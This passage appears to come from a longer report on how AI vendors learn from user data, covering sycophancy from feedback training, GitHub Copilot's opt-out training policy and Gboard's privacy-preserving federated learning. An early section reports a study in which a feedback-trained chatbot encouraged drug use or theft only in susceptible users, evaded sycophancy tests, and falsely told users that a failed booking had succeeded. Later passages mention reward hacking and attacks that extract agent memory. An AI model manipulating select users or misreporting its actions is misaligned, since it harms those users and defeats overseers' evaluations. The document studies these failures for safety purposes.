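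However, approval was well below average when users seemed to have already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and came back to say it hadn't sounded like them. People who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Waiting for the outcome therefore improves feedback only if the user finds out that something went wrong.

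The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. But the ratings come from real users, so they are a useful check on an earlier, more alarming experiment.

### Flattering only the people it works on

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used language models to play the users in that experiment. In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, as small as 2%, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. After training, the chatbot encouraged that minority and still gave everyone else sensible advice. It told the two groups apart by the character descriptions in the prompt, and the result held even when those descriptions didn't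 call the minority gullible.

An average would hardly show this. If a vendor reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, about 20 will be with susceptible people, who will have given good ratings. This chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The usual remedies did little. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they barely reduced the harmful advice, though they improved the model's scores on safety tests. In another setting, where the tool for booking tickets always failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk people out of their trips.

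Williams and colleagues designed their susceptible users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. It does show that a small group of such users can be enough for a model to learn bad behaviour, if the model can recognise them. Assistants with personal memory now have far more information about their users than these chatbots had.

### Feedback that does improve models

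A vendor can learn from a thumbs-up that someone was pleased, but not why. A follow-up message can contain much more. A user who writes "I said YES or NO only" has told the vendor what was wrong and how to fix it.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on such messages without ratings. After the user replies, the software shows the model her reply and computes how likely the model would have been to write each token of its original answer if it had known what she would say. The training signal for token y_i is

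A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ],

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and π is the model's probability. Suppose the model answered a yes-or-no question with "YES, water is wet". Once it has seen the complaint, it still finds "YES" likely, but the probability of going on might drop from 0.5 to 0.05. The signal for that token is then log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to add the extra words next time.

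The researchers trained four small open-weight models on 14,000 real conversations between people and older ChatGPT models. Of these, Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. Its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% for following precise instructions and from 13.7% to 16.2% for creative writing. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding questions. These gains are modest, but they came from old chat logs that nobody had labelled.

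This method can also teach flattery. If a user wrongly insists the answer was mistaken and the model tends to give in, the comparison will reward it for giving in sooner. The method works best when the follow-up contains something the model can recognise as true, such as an error message from a program.

Earlier results were less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' follow-up messages helped with short questions but not with longer and more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) suggests that the way researchers score the results is partly to blame. In its test, models revised 1,000 answers that real users had complained about or responded to by asking again, with and without the user's message. A large model fixed the problem in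 89% of cases with the message and 70% without it. A small model did so in 53% and 26%.

They then took the cases in which only the revision made with the user's message had fixed the problem, and asked another AI model which of the two revisions was better. It chose the right one in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. A company that lets an AI judge decide which feedback to keep may therefore discard the corrections its model most needs.

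The figures for real conversations are rough, because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic verdict on whether a problem had been fixed. A revision also counted as a success if it did what the user asked, even if the user was wrong. In a second test, the researchers put known errors into good answers, so they could tell whether a revision was correct. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%. Both tests measure whether a model can use a comment to revise one answer, which is easier than learning from the comment to give future users better answers.

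Vendors also have to decide whom a correction applies to. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the next person who wants pasta shouldn't get a vegan recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to check for this, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. Much of the rest of the feedback could still improve answers for the person who gave it, through the assistant's memory.

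How people use an answer can be more informative than what they say about it. Cursor counts the edits that stay in a programmer's code, and Fin checks whether a customer comes back with the same problem. These signals have their own faults, but a model can't make code work by complimenting the programmer.

After the episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That helps only if the company measures the right thing. At Meta, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. But people in Cheng's experiment also said they would return to the chatbot that flattered them, so return visits are weak evidence of good advice, even though they are good for business.

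### Keeping a feedback loop under control

No single signal is reliable, so developers now try to limit the damage a bad one can do. One safeguard is a held-out test, which measures something the training didn't reward. To test for sycophancy, a vendor could use the forum posts that Cheng and colleagues gave to 11 leading models. Other forum members had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. OpenAI has added sycophancy tests to its launch process. A vendor would also have to test conversations like those used in training, and compare the answers that different kinds of users get, to catch the targeting that Williams found.

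Developers also limit how far a signal can move the model. One way is to give it a small weight, as Meta did in its milder version. Another is to subtract a penalty for every step away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones, and β is the same training pressure as before. In the earlier example, lowering β from 2 to 1 reduced agreement with the false claim from 65% to 40%. But the KL penalty slows good changes as much as bad ones. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty that lowers the reward only when the model agrees with something false. In the example, a penalty of one point would cancel the effect. The developer would need software that recognises agreement reliably, and a model in training may learn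 to exploit the software's mistakes.

OpenAI tried the April 2025 update on a few users before releasing it widely, and has since changed how it uses the results of such tests. It promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates first, though volunteers, like raters, are not a random sample. Meta's researchers found that their reward model could predict how many hearts a new chatbot would get. They suggest using it to block bad releases, but only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

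Finally, a vendor needs to keep the previous version ready and monitor the new one closely after launch. OpenAI's rollback worked because the fault was obvious within two days. A model that misled only 2% of its users could stay in service much longer, and restoring the old version doesn't undo the effects of advice people have already followed.

### More ratings, same bias

In Hagiu and Wright's model, learning from another customer never makes a product worse. That is reasonable for a firm that can recognise and ignore misleading data, but the GPT-4o update suggests that even a leading laboratory can't always do so.

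More ratings reduce random error but not bias, so a larger user base doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose 50% of raters approve of an honest answer and 55% approve of a flattering one. With 100 ratings of each, a small vendor can't tell which is more popular, because chance often produces a gap of five points. With a million ratings of each, a large vendor can be practically certain that the flattering answer is more popular, and it can train its model to flatter.

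People's greater willingness to return to a flattering assistant suggests that flattery may still win customers for a while. A franker rival could lose users even if it would serve them better. This is less likely when a company buys the assistant for its staff, because the buyer cares about the finished work and isn't the one being flattered.

The most useful feedback therefore goes to the firm that can see the results of its assistant's help, which may not be the firm with the most ratings. If a chatbot drafts an apology, its maker usually learns only whether the user liked the draft. An email provider whose assistant wrote the same apology could also see how the recipient replied, if its users allow it.

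## GitHub Copilot: whose interactions may be used for training

Companies often get this kind of permission by writing it into their terms and letting people opt out. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, did so in 2026 for its coding assistant, Copilot. According to the Japanese IT company Classmethod, GitHub's documents ruled out training on data from any Copilot plan as late as 3 March. On 25 March GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on what individual users do with Copilot unless they opted out. Business customers are exempt.

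### What GitHub collects, and from whom

In its announcement, GitHub lists what it may use for training:

- prompts, and the code sent along with them
- suggestions that the user accepted or changed
- the code around the cursor
- comments and documentation
- file names, the structure of the repository (a project's store of code) and how the user moves around in it
- use of features such as chat, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings

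The list covers both context data and feedback, so GitHub can match a programmer's code with Copilot's suggestion and with what she kept of it.

The rule applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, and now also to the Max plan, according to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that students and teachers are exempt, as are Business and Enterprise customers.

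GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning files stored on its servers. But Copilot has to read private code to help with it, and GitHub may train on whatever Copilot reads during a session. Someone who uses Copilot on a private project for a year could give GitHub much of the project's code, a few lines at a time.

GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, but not with outside laboratories for training their own models. Microsoft has a direct use for the data because it also makes coding models. In November, GitHub (2026) added two of these models, MAI Code 2 and a cheaper Flash version, to Copilot.

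Users can opt out by disabling "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training" in the Copilot settings. Saltman warns in *How to Stop GitHub Training AI on Your Code* that the change can take 30 minutes to work unless the user restarts their editor. People who had already turned off an older data-collection setting stay opted out. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, Microsoft must also respect the user's choice.

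Under the terms of service that GitHub put into force in April, a user's opt-out applies only from the day they make it, so GitHub can keep what its models have already learned. The opt-out also doesn't cover code in public repositories, which GitHub and Microsoft may train on under a separate clause. Public code gives GitHub little advantage because rivals can read it too. But if a company with 700 million or more monthly users collects public material from GitHub to train a commercial model, the terms require it to let GitHub collect the company's own public material in return.

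### The evidence from Microsoft's employees

GitHub justifies the change with results from an earlier trial. Over the previous year it had trained on interactions from Microsoft employees, and it reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub gives no figures in the announcement.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an updated completion model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that users accepted and kept 20% more characters. But the same update cut the delay before a suggestion appears by 35%, and people accept more suggestions when they don't have to wait for them. The 12% is therefore a poor estimate of what interaction data adds. User data is also only one part of how Copilot's models are improved. Visual Studio Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026) mentions data curation,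 reinforcement learning with specially designed graders, and A/B tests among the steps behind Copilot's newest inline model.

The trial suggests a way around the business exemption. Microsoft's programmers work on large, old, private codebases with strict reviews, as programmers at a bank or an airline do. Microsoft can substitute their sessions for some of the customer data it is not allowed to use, which a start-up with 50 engineers cannot do. GitHub also plans to add its own employees' sessions.

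### What users object to

Brad Feld, a venture capitalist, wrote in *opt out is not consent* (2026) that he was "appalled" that GitHub hadn't asked people to opt in. By one early count of GitHub's discussion thread, only one of 39 posts supported the change, and a GitHub vice-president wrote that post. Satisfied users seldom post, so the thread shows how strongly the critics felt but not how many users agreed with them.

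Some people suspected a long-term plan. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, described a pattern in which companies win people over, "build a moat, then start shaking everybody down". In the same thread, a manager whose company uses Copilot Business complained that GitHub's email to him hadn't mentioned the business exemption.

Individuals also have less control than companies. Administrators on business plans can name files that Copilot must never read, and GitHub extended this feature to its newer agent tools (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). GitHub doesn't offer file exclusions on personal plans, where the training setting applies to all of a user's interactions or none.

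GitHub replies that its approach matches industry practice and that people who opt out keep all of Copilot's features. The only drawback of opting out is therefore the effort of finding the setting.

### How much the default decides

Even a small effort deters many people from changing a default. In a 2002 study, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had filled in an online survey whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. 48% signed up when they had to tick a box to say yes, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to say no. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found in 2020 that people who had opted out of ad targeting through the industry's scheme accounted for only 0.23% of American ad views.

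Copilot users who don't opt out of training may not all be happy to have their interactions used. In a 2013 experiment by Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein, shoppers chose between an anonymous $10 gift card and a $12 card that linked their purchases to their names. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only one in ten of those who started with the $12 card switched to the anonymous one. Both groups had the same options, so much of the difference came from which card they already held.

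A made-up example shows how much the default matters to a vendor. Suppose personal plans produce 200 million requests a day. If training is on by default and users who produce 5% of the traffic opt out, the vendor can train on 190 million requests a day. If training is off by default and users who produce 10% of the traffic opt in, it can train on 20 million. The difference is a little over three doublings of data, each of which adds the same improvement on a logarithmic curve like Bing's.

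A rival a tenth of the size would lose the same three doublings, so an opt-in rule for everyone would leave the gap between the two unchanged, unless the larger firm had learned what it needed before the rule took effect. Hagiu and Wright warn about that case.

### An advantage without the best customers

GitHub still has plenty of data. Copilot handled more than 61 billion inline suggestion requests in 90 days, according to Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026). That is about 680 million a day, compared with 400 million for Cursor's Tab. If exemptions and opt-outs removed 90% of those requests, the remaining 68 million a day would be enough for two of Cursor's training batches.

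GitHub lacks the right mix of interactions. Training on students' exercises and weekend projects gives a model few examples of the work that companies pay most for, such as changing a payment system without breaking the forty programs that depend on it. Students are also exempt, so the pool consists mainly of hobbyists, freelancers and open-source developers, some of them highly skilled.

In the learning curve from the first section, 10N/(N + 1), N is the number of users, in millions, that a vendor may learn from. A vendor with 1 million individual users and 4 million business users learns only from the individuals and reaches 5.0. A smaller rival with 2 million individual users reaches 6.7. If the larger vendor could learn from all 5 million of its users, it would reach 8.3. The vendor with the most revenue can therefore have the weaker feedback loop, and vendors have a reason to offer personal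 plans cheaply or for free.

Most large vendors exempt business customers from having their interactions used for training, as Cursor does on its enterprise plan, so the exemption rarely puts one vendor at a disadvantage to another. But it reduces the advantage they all gain from learning from users in the most profitable part of the market. Other sources of data then matter more, including a vendor's own staff, paid experts and the synthetic tasks Cursor builds.

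A vendor can still learn a little from exempt customers. Under its licence terms for pre-release software, GitHub won't train language models on a customer's inputs or outputs unless the customer tells it to, but it does analyse usage to improve the software. With terms like these, a vendor can run A/B tests on exempt customers to choose between two models, but the tests provide no training examples.

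### One developer, somebody else's code

A freelance programmer might pay for Copilot Pro himself and use it to write billing software for a client. How his account is set up largely determines whether GitHub trains on his sessions.

If the client pays for an organisation on GitHub and has added Ben's account to it, even as an outside collaborator, GitHub excludes his data from training. Saltman describes the rule as covering the whole account, so Ben's hobby projects would be exempt too. GitHub loses some data it could have used, but it doesn't have to work out who owns each file.

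If the client keeps its code on another service, or sends it to Ben in a folder, nothing connects his account to a paying organisation. GitHub can't distinguish the client's billing software from Ben's weekend project, so by default it may train on both. The same applies to an employee who uses a separate private account at work.

Under the terms, Ben licenses his inputs to GitHub. But his contract with the client probably makes the client the owner of the code and requires him to keep it secret, so he may be granting rights he doesn't have. The terms make users responsible for having the right to post other people's content and for covering GitHub's costs if their use of the service leads to a claim. The client never accepted these terms, and its simplest legal claim would be against Ben.

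The chance that a model will repeat a particular piece of the client's code is probably small, because models mostly memorise text they have seen many times. Ben could still have broken his promise of secrecy when the code went into the training data, whether or not a model ever repeats it.

An employer can't change the training setting on someone's personal account, so Washington State University restricts which accounts staff may use. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows Copilot for university code only through licences the university manages, with an exception for staff who have turned training off on a personal plan and obtained written approval. The university relies on staff to follow this rule because it can't see which setting they chose.

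### How other vendors set the default

Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025. To keep using the service, existing Claude users had to choose by 8 October whether to allow training, on a screen where the switch allowing it was already on. Slack's rule applies to whole companies, so an employee can't opt out alone.

| | GitHub Copilot, personal plans | Claude, personal plans | Slack |
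|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On | A required choice, preset to on | On for models that rank and recommend, off for generative models |
| How long the vendor keeps the data | Chats on github.com for the life of the account | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | As long as the customer's settings say |
| Who is exempt | Business, Enterprise, students, teachers, members of paying organisations | Business, government, education and API customers | Companies that opt out |

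The retention period in the first column is new. In August, GitHub (2026) said that it would merge its web chat with its cloud agent no earlier than 28 September and end its 28-day limit on keeping chats. Users can refuse training without losing access to Copilot, but those who reject the merged product lose it on GitHub's website and mobile app. GitHub doesn't necessarily train on the chats it keeps, but keeping them longer gives it more to train on if the user has left the training setting on.

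Business customers have protection only if their contracts provide it, and many contracts don't. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) cites an analysis in which 92% of AI vendors' contracts claimed rights to customer data beyond what the service needed, compared with a market average of 63%. Older clauses that let a vendor "improve" its products may also cover AI training. Small firms often accept the standard contract without reading it, although large customers can get such clauses removed.

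### The legal basis in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but it requires a clear action by the person. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Planet49, an online lottery company, because a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent. For the same reason, a setting that is on by default wouldn't count as consent either.

In its privacy statement, GitHub (2026) instead relies on its "legitimate interests" for users in the European Economic Area and the UK. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh that interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that AI training can meet these conditions, and it told regulators to consider what people could reasonably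 have expected.

GitHub easily meets the first condition. The second is harder, because its success with Microsoft employees' data shows that such data helps, but also that GitHub can get some of it without using customers' data. A month's notice and a free opt-out help GitHub meet the third, but it had earlier assured users that it trained on nobody's data, so people who signed up then had no reason to expect the change.

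In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts on this basis, partly because users could object. The ruling gives GitHub only limited support, because a Copilot session in a private repository isn't public.

The GDPR gives Ben's client little protection, because it covers information about people and most source code contains none. The client has to rely on its contract with Ben, copyright and trade-secret law.

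### Quiet changes and deleted models

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned companies that have collected data under one set of privacy promises not to quietly loosen them to train AI. PYMNTS interprets this as a warning to business software vendors as well.

GitHub's change would be hard to attack on this ground because the company announced it a month in advance, wrote to users, and applied it to interactions from 24 April onward. A company that changed its terms without telling anyone and then trained on ten years of stored files would be in a much weaker position.

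The FTC's strongest remedy is to make a company delete the model as well as the data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but for most of them it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. In a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order in 2022 over a diet app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The European regulators' 2024 opinion also allows a model to be erased if milder measures aren't enough.

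Deleting the model takes away what the company gained, whereas a fine can be smaller than the model's value, and deleting only the data leaves the model with what it learned. However, these orders all concerned specialised products. A regulator would find it much harder to justify destroying a general model with millions of users over a fault in a small part of its training data.

Copilot's newest inline model was also trained partly on suggestions generated by its predecessor, according to the second part of Visual Studio Code's series. If a regulator ordered a company to delete a model whose output had been used to train other models, the regulator would also have to decide what to do about those models. A vendor that can't trace which data went into which model could lose more than the regulator intended.

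### Whether trust keeps customers

People often threaten to leave a service over its use of their data, but fewer do. After WhatsApp announced new privacy terms in January 2021, millions of people downloaded Signal or Telegram. WhatsApp postponed the terms by three months and then introduced them. By 2025 it had more than three billion users. But leaving WhatsApp means losing touch with people who stay, which isn't a problem for a programmer who switches assistants.

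Brethof AI found that developers can stay in their editor and run Copilot's chat and agents on a model on their own computer, without a GitHub account, although inline suggestions still need one. The 61 billion requests date from the summer after the change, so there was no mass exit. However, that figure includes business customers and doesn't show how many individuals stayed and opted out.

Companies that sell to businesses seem to take the threat more seriously. In August 2023, customers noticed that Zoom's terms appeared to let it train AI on their meetings. Within a week, Zoom had promised not to train AI on customers' audio, video or chats.

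Such a promise is valuable because it persuades customers to let an assistant read their private code. But any competitor can quickly add the same promise to its contracts, so the promise alone gives little advantage. A long record of keeping it would take a competitor years to match, and GitHub damaged its record with individual users when it changed the rule.

The change may still increase sales of Business and Enterprise licences, because an employer that adopts a rule like WSU's has to buy them for staff who might otherwise have used their own accounts. GitHub then loses the training data from those programmers.

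## Google's keyboard: learning from typing that stays on the phone

People also refuse to let their data be used for training because a model can memorise text and repeat it to a stranger. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on copyrighted books. On a plain request, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

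The web contains many copies of a famous novel but probably no more than one of a private email, so this result is a poor guide to how often a model would repeat the email. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) found no personal information in the text that Google's newer models had memorised, within the limits of its tests.

An assistant's stored memory is a more direct risk, because it holds exact facts about one person. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) found that an attacker could extract users' private requests from an agent's memory just by sending the agent carefully worded messages. Assistants typically keep each user's memory separate, but *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack on assistants that do this.

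Google has worked on the first of these risks since 2017 in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which learns from some of the most private text people write.

### How a phone trains a shared model

Gboard gets feedback without any extra effort from the user. Its model predicts the next word, and the word the person then types shows whether the prediction was right. In federated learning, the phone trains on this feedback locally instead of sending the text to Google.

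*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Google's server sends the current model to phones that are charging and on an unmetered network. The model has only 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, so a phone can train it. Each phone adjusts its copy using its owner's typing, then sends back only the change in the parameters, called an update. The server combines updates from about 6,500 phones to improve the shared model, then starts another round. Training usually takes a few hundred to a few thousand rounds.

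An update can still reveal what someone typed. If one phone's update makes "biopsy" much more likely after "my", its owner has probably typed those words. For some models, Google therefore adds secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the sum of many updates. The finished model could still memorise a rare phrase, so Google also uses differential privacy, which limits the size of each update and adds random noise.

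The phone first shrinks any update Δ_i that is longer than a limit C:

Δ_i′ = Δ_i × min(1, C / ‖Δ_i‖).

Here ‖Δ_i‖ is the length of the update. Leaving out some refinements, the server then computes

new model = old model + (Δ_1′ + Δ_2′ + … + Δ_m′ + noise) / m,

where m is the number of phones in the round. In Google's usual setting, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 7C, seven times the most that any single phone can add. One person's unusual phrase disappears in it. A pattern that thousands of phones share, such as "you" after "thank", builds up over many rounds and stands out. Google also correlates the noise between rounds, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise.

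### What ε promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one participant can affect the result. A training process M satisfies it if

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ.

P is probability. D is the typing data on all the phones, and D′ is the same data with one phone's contribution removed. S is any set of models that training might produce. The limit must hold for every S, whichever phone is removed, and also with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε makes the limit stricter. Google sets δ, a small allowance for exceeding the limit, at one in ten billion.

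With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so Ana's phone can make any outcome at most about 2.72 times as likely (ignoring δ). If someone who studies the finished model starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that her typing was in the data, the model can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the estimate could rise above 99%.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, call ε = 1 strong and ε = 10 reasonable. "Reasonable" is generous for ε = 10 if a user can rely only on the formula, but Xu and Zhang cite research in which private models seem to leak less than the worst case the formula allows.

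The guarantee also covers only one model. If Ana's phone helps train two models with ε = 1 each, the limit for both together is ε = 2.

### What Google has achieved

By early 2024 Google had launched more than 30 Gboard models with values of ε between 0.994 and 13.69. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, which they later updated, report that by May 2025 all of Gboard's federated models had such guarantees. They also give results from four countries:

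| Model | Estimated phones | Phones per round | Rounds | ε | Next words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 12,000 | 2,000 | 0.98 | 14.0% |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | 8.9 million | 6,500 | 2,350 | 3.93 | 5.9% |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 6,500 | 1,280 | 3.46 | 14.0% |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 6,000 | 320 | 8.19 | 13.7% |

The best comparison is between Brazil and Portugal, whose models are about equally accurate. Brazil has 20 times as many phones and a far stronger privacy guarantee. One phone's data can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely in Brazil, compared with about 3,600 times in Portugal.

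More phones strengthen the privacy guarantee because each one has to take part less often. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, each phone takes part at least once every 153 rounds or so, or about 20 times in 3,000 rounds. With 16.6 million phones, each needs to take part only twice. The number of phones isn't the only factor, though. Spain has a better guarantee than Indonesia with half the phones, partly because its model needed fewer rounds. Google launched a model for Mexico at ε = 11.58 despite having about ten million phones there.

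The noise did little harm to Gboard's accuracy. In live tests in the United States, Brazil, India and Mexico, Xu and colleagues compared private models with the non-private neural networks they replaced. The private models' accuracy was 0.1% to 0.4% higher, and the rate at which people picked their suggestions changed by less than 0.4% either way. The private models had first trained on public web text, which may have offset some of the noise's effect.

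Differential privacy reduces performance much more in larger models. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. Google's tests detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model but none in this one. However, the model performs only about as well as non-private models from five years before. On one test of general knowledge it scored 11%, compared with 40% for a Gemma model of the same size that Google trained without differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person, so someone who wrote a hundred passages has much less protection than someone who wrote one.

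### Synthetic typing

Google has since found a partial substitute for people's messages in text written by large models. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how these models turn public articles into chats or invent conversations between family members. Small Gboard models first trained on this text predicted real users' next words 22.8% better, in relative terms, than models first trained on ordinary web text.

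That lead shrank to a slight edge in accuracy once both kinds of model had also trained privately on real typing, though the models that started on synthetic chats trained faster. Google still considers private training on real typing critical before launch. Any company with access to a good general model can produce synthetic chats, so they help a newcomer catch up, but real typing still adds something that the large models don't supply.

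Private data can also improve a large model that isn't trained on it. To train Gboard's proofreading model, Google had Gemini add typical mistakes to clean sentences, producing pairs of wrong and right versions. Google then used a small model, trained privately on phones, to help estimate which pairs most resembled real typing, and gave those pairs more weight.

### The typing leaves the phone after all

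*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) says that raw typing stayed on each device. In Google's newest system, phones instead encrypt the training data itself and upload it to Google's servers, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

The servers use secure hardware, meaning processors that keep their memory encrypted and can prove which program they are running. Before uploading anything, the phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to use the data. A separate service, also running on secure hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Outsiders can read the code and check that it adds the promised noise before releasing a model.

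The old system depended on which phones happened to be free. During the 38 days Google spent training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Most of the others never received a task. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. With all the data in one place, Google can also spread each phone's turns evenly. For an English model, no phone took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, compared with a maximum of eight under the old system.

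Google then tested a new English model on groups of 3.5 million phones. People typed as fast as with the existing model and corrected it no more often, although the new model used a third of the privacy budget (measured on a different scale from ε). Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Users now have to trust the hardware as well as the mathematics. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure processors have known weaknesses, and an attacker may learn something from outside signs such as a program's running time. Secure hardware also can't stop a model from memorising its training data, so Google still needs the noise. The largest model Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, compared with 1.5 trillion in SpaceX's Grok 4.5.

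### Why noise favours large firms

Suppose a vendor wants to know what share of its users prefer short replies. Each user contributes a 0 or a 1, and the vendor adds noise to the total before dividing by the number of users, n. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the error it causes in the average is

σ / n.

If two firms add the same amount of noise, the error it causes is therefore a hundredth as large for a firm with 100,000 contributors as for one with 1,000. Ordinary sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of contributors, so without noise the larger firm's error would be a tenth of the smaller firm's.

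The noise can be tiny if a vendor asks a single question, but it must be much larger if the vendor asks thousands of questions about the same people, and training a model is like asking millions. The table assumes noise with a standard deviation of 100 users and an even split of opinion, and it gives errors in percentage points.

| Contributors | Sampling error | Error from privacy noise | Combined error |
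|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

The noise widens a tenfold difference in precision to more than fiftyfold, so strong privacy can favour large firms. A rule that required the same ε from everyone would hurt small vendors most, whereas an opt-in rule can leave the gap between vendors unchanged. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, noise lengthens the flat start of the curve, which an incumbent may already have passed.

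The effect shrinks as the number of contributors grows. A firm with 100,000 contributors already knows the answer to within a fraction of a point, so ten million would hardly improve it. Small firms can also ask fewer questions, accept a larger ε or start from a better public model. At Gboard, training on public text first saved about 1,000 rounds of private training. Google has also published much of its code, so rivals can copy the method more easily than they can get access to 17.8 million phones.

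### Where the method fails for assistants

A keyboard needs to learn what many people have in common, but an agent often needs to learn from something only one customer has shown it. As in web search, user data is most valuable for unusual requests. Differential privacy is designed to keep a model from depending much on any one person's data, so it also keeps the model from learning much from a correction that only one person makes. A vendor could still use it to learn a preference that many people share, such as a dislike of long answers.

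Long agent tasks cause practical problems too. A phone or laptop can't train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and one session may contain more text than a person types in a month. If the vendor's engineers can't read the sessions, they will also find it harder to spot the kind of reward hacking that Cursor's staff caught by watching Composer.

A guarantee that protects each individual may not protect a business customer. If 500 employees all type the code name of a secret product, removing one employee's data changes almost nothing, so a model can learn the name without violating the guarantee for any individual. To protect the company, the vendor has to treat all of the company's employees as a single contributor. Fin would then have only about 8,000 contributors, despite handling millions of conversations a week. A legal software vendor with 200 client firms would have 200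 contributors, and the noise in the table would cause an error of 50 percentage points.

Differential privacy in training also doesn't protect the material an assistant reads while it works. To answer a question about a contract, a model needs the contract's actual words. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) note that generative models usually process data unencrypted, and that cryptographic methods for avoiding this are still inefficient and hard to scale. They propose running the model in secure hardware instead.

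Another option is to run the model on the user's device. Gangwar (2026) reports in *SwiftKey’s answer to Gboard’s Rambler mode has one big privacy advantage* that the rival keyboard SwiftKey can turn rambling speech into tidy text offline, while Gboard's version needs a connection. On-device processing suits small tasks better than an agent that needs the largest models.

Personal memory has the same problem, because an assistant that remembers someone's allergy only approximately is dangerous. *DP-MemView* (2026) proposes keeping the memory exact and limiting how much the assistant's replies can together reveal about a protected fact. That limit has to still allow the assistant to use the fact in replies where the user needs it.

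Adding noise also doesn't mean users have consented. Gboard users can opt out, but those who never noticed the setting haven't agreed to anything, and the arguments about Copilot's defaults apply here too.

### Learning from totals

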